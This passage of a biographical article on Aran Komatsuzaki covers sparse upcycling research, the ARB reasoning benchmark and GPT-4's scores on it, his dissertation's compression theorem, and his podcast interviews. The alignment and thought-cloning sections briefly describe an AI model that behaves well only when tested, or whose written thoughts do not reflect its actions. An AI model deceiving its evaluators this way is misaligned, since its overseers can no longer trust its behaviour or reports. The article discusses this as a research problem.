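Later work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which upcycling is worthwhile. *OLMoE* (2024) reports a test of upcycling on a dense model with about a billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The upcycled model performed better at first, but a sparse model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens. That is a quarter of the dense model's tokens, and well short of 120 percent of its compute budget even though the sparse model uses more compute per token. The paper suggests that the copied parameters were already too well suited to a dense model to leave much room for exploration. Upcycling also tied the developers to the old model's design choices.

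Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, put this into a formula. They trained dense models with up to a billion parameters, upcycled them at different stages, and fitted the loss as

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens in dense training, D₂ the number after upcycling, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ lowers the starting loss through the first factor. But it also weakens the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. Their explanation is that copies of a very well trained layer are already near a good solution and have trouble becoming different from one another. This qualifies the 2022 finding that the amount of dense training hardly mattered, which came from one vision model and a fixed, fairly short continuation.

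Liew and colleagues also estimate the point beyond which training from scratch is more efficient. For a dense model with a billion parameters, their formula puts this point at only about 4 billion tokens. The OLMoE model of roughly that size lost its lead over training from scratch only after about a hundred times as many tokens, so the threshold probably depends heavily on the training setup.

Several papers from 2026 try to fix problems with upcycling. *Marco-MoE* (2026) reports that it speeds up training but that identical copies struggle to specialize. The Google team had found that adding random noise, an obvious remedy, had no effect in small amounts and did harm in large ones. *SPRI* (2026) instead uses a matrix decomposition of the old weights to give each expert a different part of them. *EMO* (2026) adds experts in stages, on the grounds that a single jump to a large number is too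 abrupt. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version that avoids the initial dip by cutting the feedforward layer into pieces before copying them and setting up the router so that each token gets one copy of every piece.

The 2022 paper recommended upcycling in two situations. The first was when developers had a trained model and a limited budget. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives much the same advice for an existing checkpoint and a short period of further training. The second was when developers did not know whether they wanted a dense or a sparse model, since they could train the dense one first and convert it later. For developers who already know they want a sparse model, the 2026 paper recommends training it directly, because dense training uses up tokens that the sparse model could have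 learned from.

### ARB and DuckAI

In 2023 Komatsuzaki turned from training models to testing them. *ARB* (Sawada, Paleka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Advanced Reasoning Benchmark, a set of questions meant to be harder than existing tests, which were becoming too easy for models. Eight of the paper's nine authors give DuckAI as an affiliation, and five, including Komatsuzaki, also give Georgia Tech. He is listed last, and he writes in his dissertation that he led the team.

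ARB has 1,207 questions. Just over half are multiple-choice questions from a US bar exam course, and another 346 come from practice tests for medical school admission. The 234 problems in mathematics and physics are the difficult ones, and many come from doctoral qualifying exams. The team made the questions available only through an online interface to keep crawlers from collecting them for training data, though nearly all came from published books.

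The grading depended on the type of answer. A program checked multiple-choice answers, and accepted numerical ones within 1 percent of the right value. Formulas often needed a person to judge whether two expressions were equivalent, and team members with mathematical training marked the proofs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did well on the law and medical questions but poorly on the rest:

| Type of problem (text only) | Number | Correct answers from GPT-4 |
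|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, numerical | 52 | 3% |
| Mathematics, formula | 34 | 18% |
| Mathematics, proof | 19 | 5% |
| Physics, numerical | 80 | 6% |
| Physics, formula | 18 | 28% |

The figures for the larger groups come from samples of 20 to 40 problems. Even the best result overstates reasoning ability, because only 12 percent of the physics formulas came with sound reasoning. The team suspected that GPT-4 had memorized some of the answers.

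They also tested whether GPT-4 could replace human graders. It turned each reference solution into a 10-point marking scheme, then used the scheme to grade its own answers. Its marks correlated well with human ones, at 0.78 to 0.91. But it marked proofs too high, giving them 3.8 points on average where people gave 2.65, and it awarded undeserved credit in 40 percent of cases. Sawada and colleagues concluded that the method could not yet replace human graders.

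GPT-4 could complete about one of the 19 exam proofs, but AI systems in 2026 prove conjectures that had been open for decades.

### The dissertation

Komatsuzaki defended his dissertation over Zoom on 14 November 2023, and his committee approved it the same day. In it, he presents his projects as improvements to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. The one-epoch paper and upcycling concern training, GPT-J mainly concerns architecture, and LAION-400M concerns data. ARB measures the results. The dissertation also has three mathematical chapters. In one, he argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, can get stuck in a feedforward layer without layer normalization. The other two concern compression.

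The main compression theorem is meant to explain why sparse models need so many parameters. Komatsuzaki illustrates this with a tiny network that applies rules such as "receive a present, therefore happy" and "pass an exam, therefore happy". A separate hidden unit detects each pair of words. Merging the two units into one that responds to any two of the four words saves a row of the weight matrix, but the network then also outputs "happy" for "receive an exam".

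The theorem generalizes this. Let N₁, …, N_l be the inputs to l hidden units, and assume that they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each unit switches on when its input reaches 1. Let A be the event that at least one of them does. A compressed layer has fewer units, each of which switches on when some weighted sum of the N's reaches a threshold, and B is the event that at least one of these does. Suppose the compressed layer has only a share β₁ of the original number of units but must detect at least a larger share β₂ of the cases in which A occurs. Then

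P(A | B) → 0 as σ → 0

so that nearly all of the compressed layer's detections are false alarms. With β₂ × l units there would be no such problem, since the layer could keep that many of the original units and drop the rest.

The proof is geometric. When σ is small, A is rare, and when it occurs, almost always just one input has barely reached 1. The vector (N₁, …, N_l) then lies close to one of the l points (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0), …, each equally likely. To detect a share β₂ of the cases, the compressed layer must cover that share of the points. It has too few units to cover each of those points separately, so some unit must cover two. Because that unit computes a weighted sum, it must also respond halfway between them, near (½, ½, 0, …, 0). That point is only 1/√2 from the origin, compared with 1 for the original points.

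The probability of a normal vector reaching distance d falls roughly as exp(−d²/2σ²). The merged unit therefore switches on with a probability of about exp(−1/4σ²), against about exp(−1/2σ²) for A, and the ratio of A's probability to the merged unit's goes to zero as σ does. Even at σ = 1/3, with four units, A has a probability of about 0.005, while N₁ + N₂ reaches 1 with a probability of about 0.017, so at least two thirds of the merged unit's detections are false.

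In his dissertation, Komatsuzaki calls this result the theoretical basis of sparse upcycling. Georgia Tech, in its notice of the defence, says only that it "may explain" the power of mixtures of experts. The cautious wording is better, because the theorem assumes independent normal inputs and units that are either on or off, whereas real Transformers have correlated inputs and graded activations. The theorem is proved only for increasingly rare events, although Komatsuzaki reports simulations in which the effect appears at moderate values. It is also about fewer units within a layer, although the dissertation sometimes refers to fewer layers.

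More importantly, the theorem does not include a router. It gives a reason why a wide layer can do things that a narrow one cannot, which applies equally to a wide dense layer. A mixture of experts is appealing in practice because it gets some of the benefit of width while computing only a small part of the layer for each token, and the theorem does not address how well that works. It also does not show that trained experts resemble the independent detectors it assumes. The experts in a newly upcycled layer do not, because all 32 are identical and could be compressed into one without loss. If they later become incompressible, it is through training, and the main problem the studies of 2025 and 2026 found is that it is hard to make the copies specialize.

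## Interviews, public views and present role, 2022 to 2026

Komatsuzaki gave two long podcast interviews before he finished his doctorate. Michaël Trazzi recorded the first for The Inside View in June 2022 but did not release it until July 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the recording and its release. The second came out in 2023 on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Redpoint.

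The published outlines of both interviews list topics without his answers, so they do not establish his position on any of them. His work bears on several of the disputes the hosts raised.

### Alignment and the release of GPT-J

Trazzi's topics included what Komatsuzaki meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI about as capable as people at most mental work, and whether scale is enough to reach it. They also included alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend), the use of AIs to align other AIs, and regulation of access to AGI.

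One question was whether alignment is like other machine learning problems. If it is, researchers can define a measure of bad behaviour and train the model until the measure is low, much as they reduce errors in image recognition. The main difficulty is deception, because a model that behaves well only because it is being tested gets the same score as one that always behaves well.

Caballero raised a related problem in his own 2022 interview with Trazzi. He called alignment a collection of inverse scaling problems, meaning that it does not improve steadily as compute, data and parameters increase. Some desirable properties might improve for a while and then get worse. If so, good results from small models would be weak evidence about much larger ones.

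Trazzi also asked whether releasing GPT-J had sped up AI development. The release probably did little for the leading companies, since OpenAI had a far stronger model a year earlier, although Google adopted parallel layers for PaLM. It more clearly helped researchers and smaller companies, who could now modify a fairly capable model themselves. But a larger open model overtook GPT-J within eight months, so many of them would not have had to wait long if GPT-J had not been released.

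### Open models, thought cloning and academia

Jacob Effron and Jordan Segall, partners at Redpoint, interviewed Komatsuzaki for Unsupervised Learning's *EleutherAI's Aran Komatsuzaki on Open-Source Models' Future and Thought Cloning*. They spent nearly eight minutes discussing open and closed models, then two and a half on how people would use the open ones.

In practice, Komatsuzaki has mostly favored openness, as with GPT-J and LAION-400M, though his team restricted access to ARB's questions.

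Thought cloning was then a new idea, which Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune proposed in 2023 as an extension of imitation learning. In imitation learning, an AI agent learns to copy a demonstrator's actions. Their agent also learns to copy the demonstrator's thoughts. At each step it writes a thought in ordinary language, based on its goal, observations and earlier thoughts, and then uses that thought to help choose an action.

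The method could make agents safer, since a person or program could read a dangerous plan and stop the agent before it acts. This works only if the written thoughts really guide the actions, which is again the problem of deception. Hu and Clune tested the method in a simple simulated grid world, and a program generated the demonstrator's thoughts, so their results do not show how well the method would work with recordings of people thinking aloud.

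The hosts also covered models that understand video, AGI, whether a single model would come to handle every task, and academia's influence on large language models. That influence can depend heavily on access to hardware, as it did in Komatsuzaki's own career. He had a single GPU for his 2019 experiments, and his two larger training projects, GPT-J and sparse upcycling, both depended on Google.

### His written views on scale

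Komatsuzaki's papers show what he thought about scale better than the interview outlines do. By Caballero's account, he was predicting in 2019 that scaling would take over everything. The success of GPT-3 about a year later made that prediction look good. But he did not think larger models were enough by themselves, and in his 2020 review he also called for retrieval and mixture of experts.

Komatsuzaki returned to mixture of experts in 2023. In his dissertation, he argues that the logic typical of human speech and thought leads to sparsity when translated into a neural network, and therefore requires a larger network. He adds that most large language models were still dense because sparse ones had traditionally cost too much to train.

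Cost soon became less of an obstacle. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them used for each token. DeepSeek trained it from scratch rather than upcycling a dense model. Its success supports Komatsuzaki's preference for sparse models, but not necessarily his explanation, since saving compute is reason enough to build one.

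Retrieval has also become common, though mostly without the joint training of search and language model that he proposed in 2020. Developers more often connect a finished model to a search engine or document collection and add the results to its input. They can then update the documents without retraining the model, but the model does not learn during its original training what to look up.

### Sharing papers on X

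Komatsuzaki reads new papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. He publishes short summaries of the papers on X under the name arankomatsuzaki. In 2026, his X profile described him as sharing AI research.

A summary like this repeats a paper's claims, and posting it does not mean he agrees with them or has checked the results. It also leaves out most of the evidence. A one-sentence summary of his own 2019 paper, for example, could easily have given its rule without the small experiments behind it.

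### Work since the doctorate

Komatsuzaki's X profile in 2026 listed Georgia Tech and Google as former affiliations but no current employer. Brief web and news searches did not find a current employer or a personal home page. His posts about papers do not show whether he has a job or earns money from the account.

In 2026, his Hugging Face profile listed DuckAI as his only organization and ARB as his only paper. His GitHub profile in late 2024 listed EleutherAI instead. Neither profile is good evidence of a job, since people often leave old affiliations on such pages.

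The most popular of his own projects on GitHub was Diff-DALLE, with 64 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Another, Alpha-Transformer, combined a Transformer with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and was meant to speed up AlphaZero's search through possible moves. He had also written tools for preparing text data and an unofficial version of a published method for representing words. The list of projects gives no dates, so it does not show whether he was still working on any of them.

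In mid-2025, the newest item on Aran Komatsuzaki's dblp page was his dissertation, which dblp lists under 2024. The newest research paper there was ARB, from July 2023. dblp does not index everything, so it may have missed some of his work.
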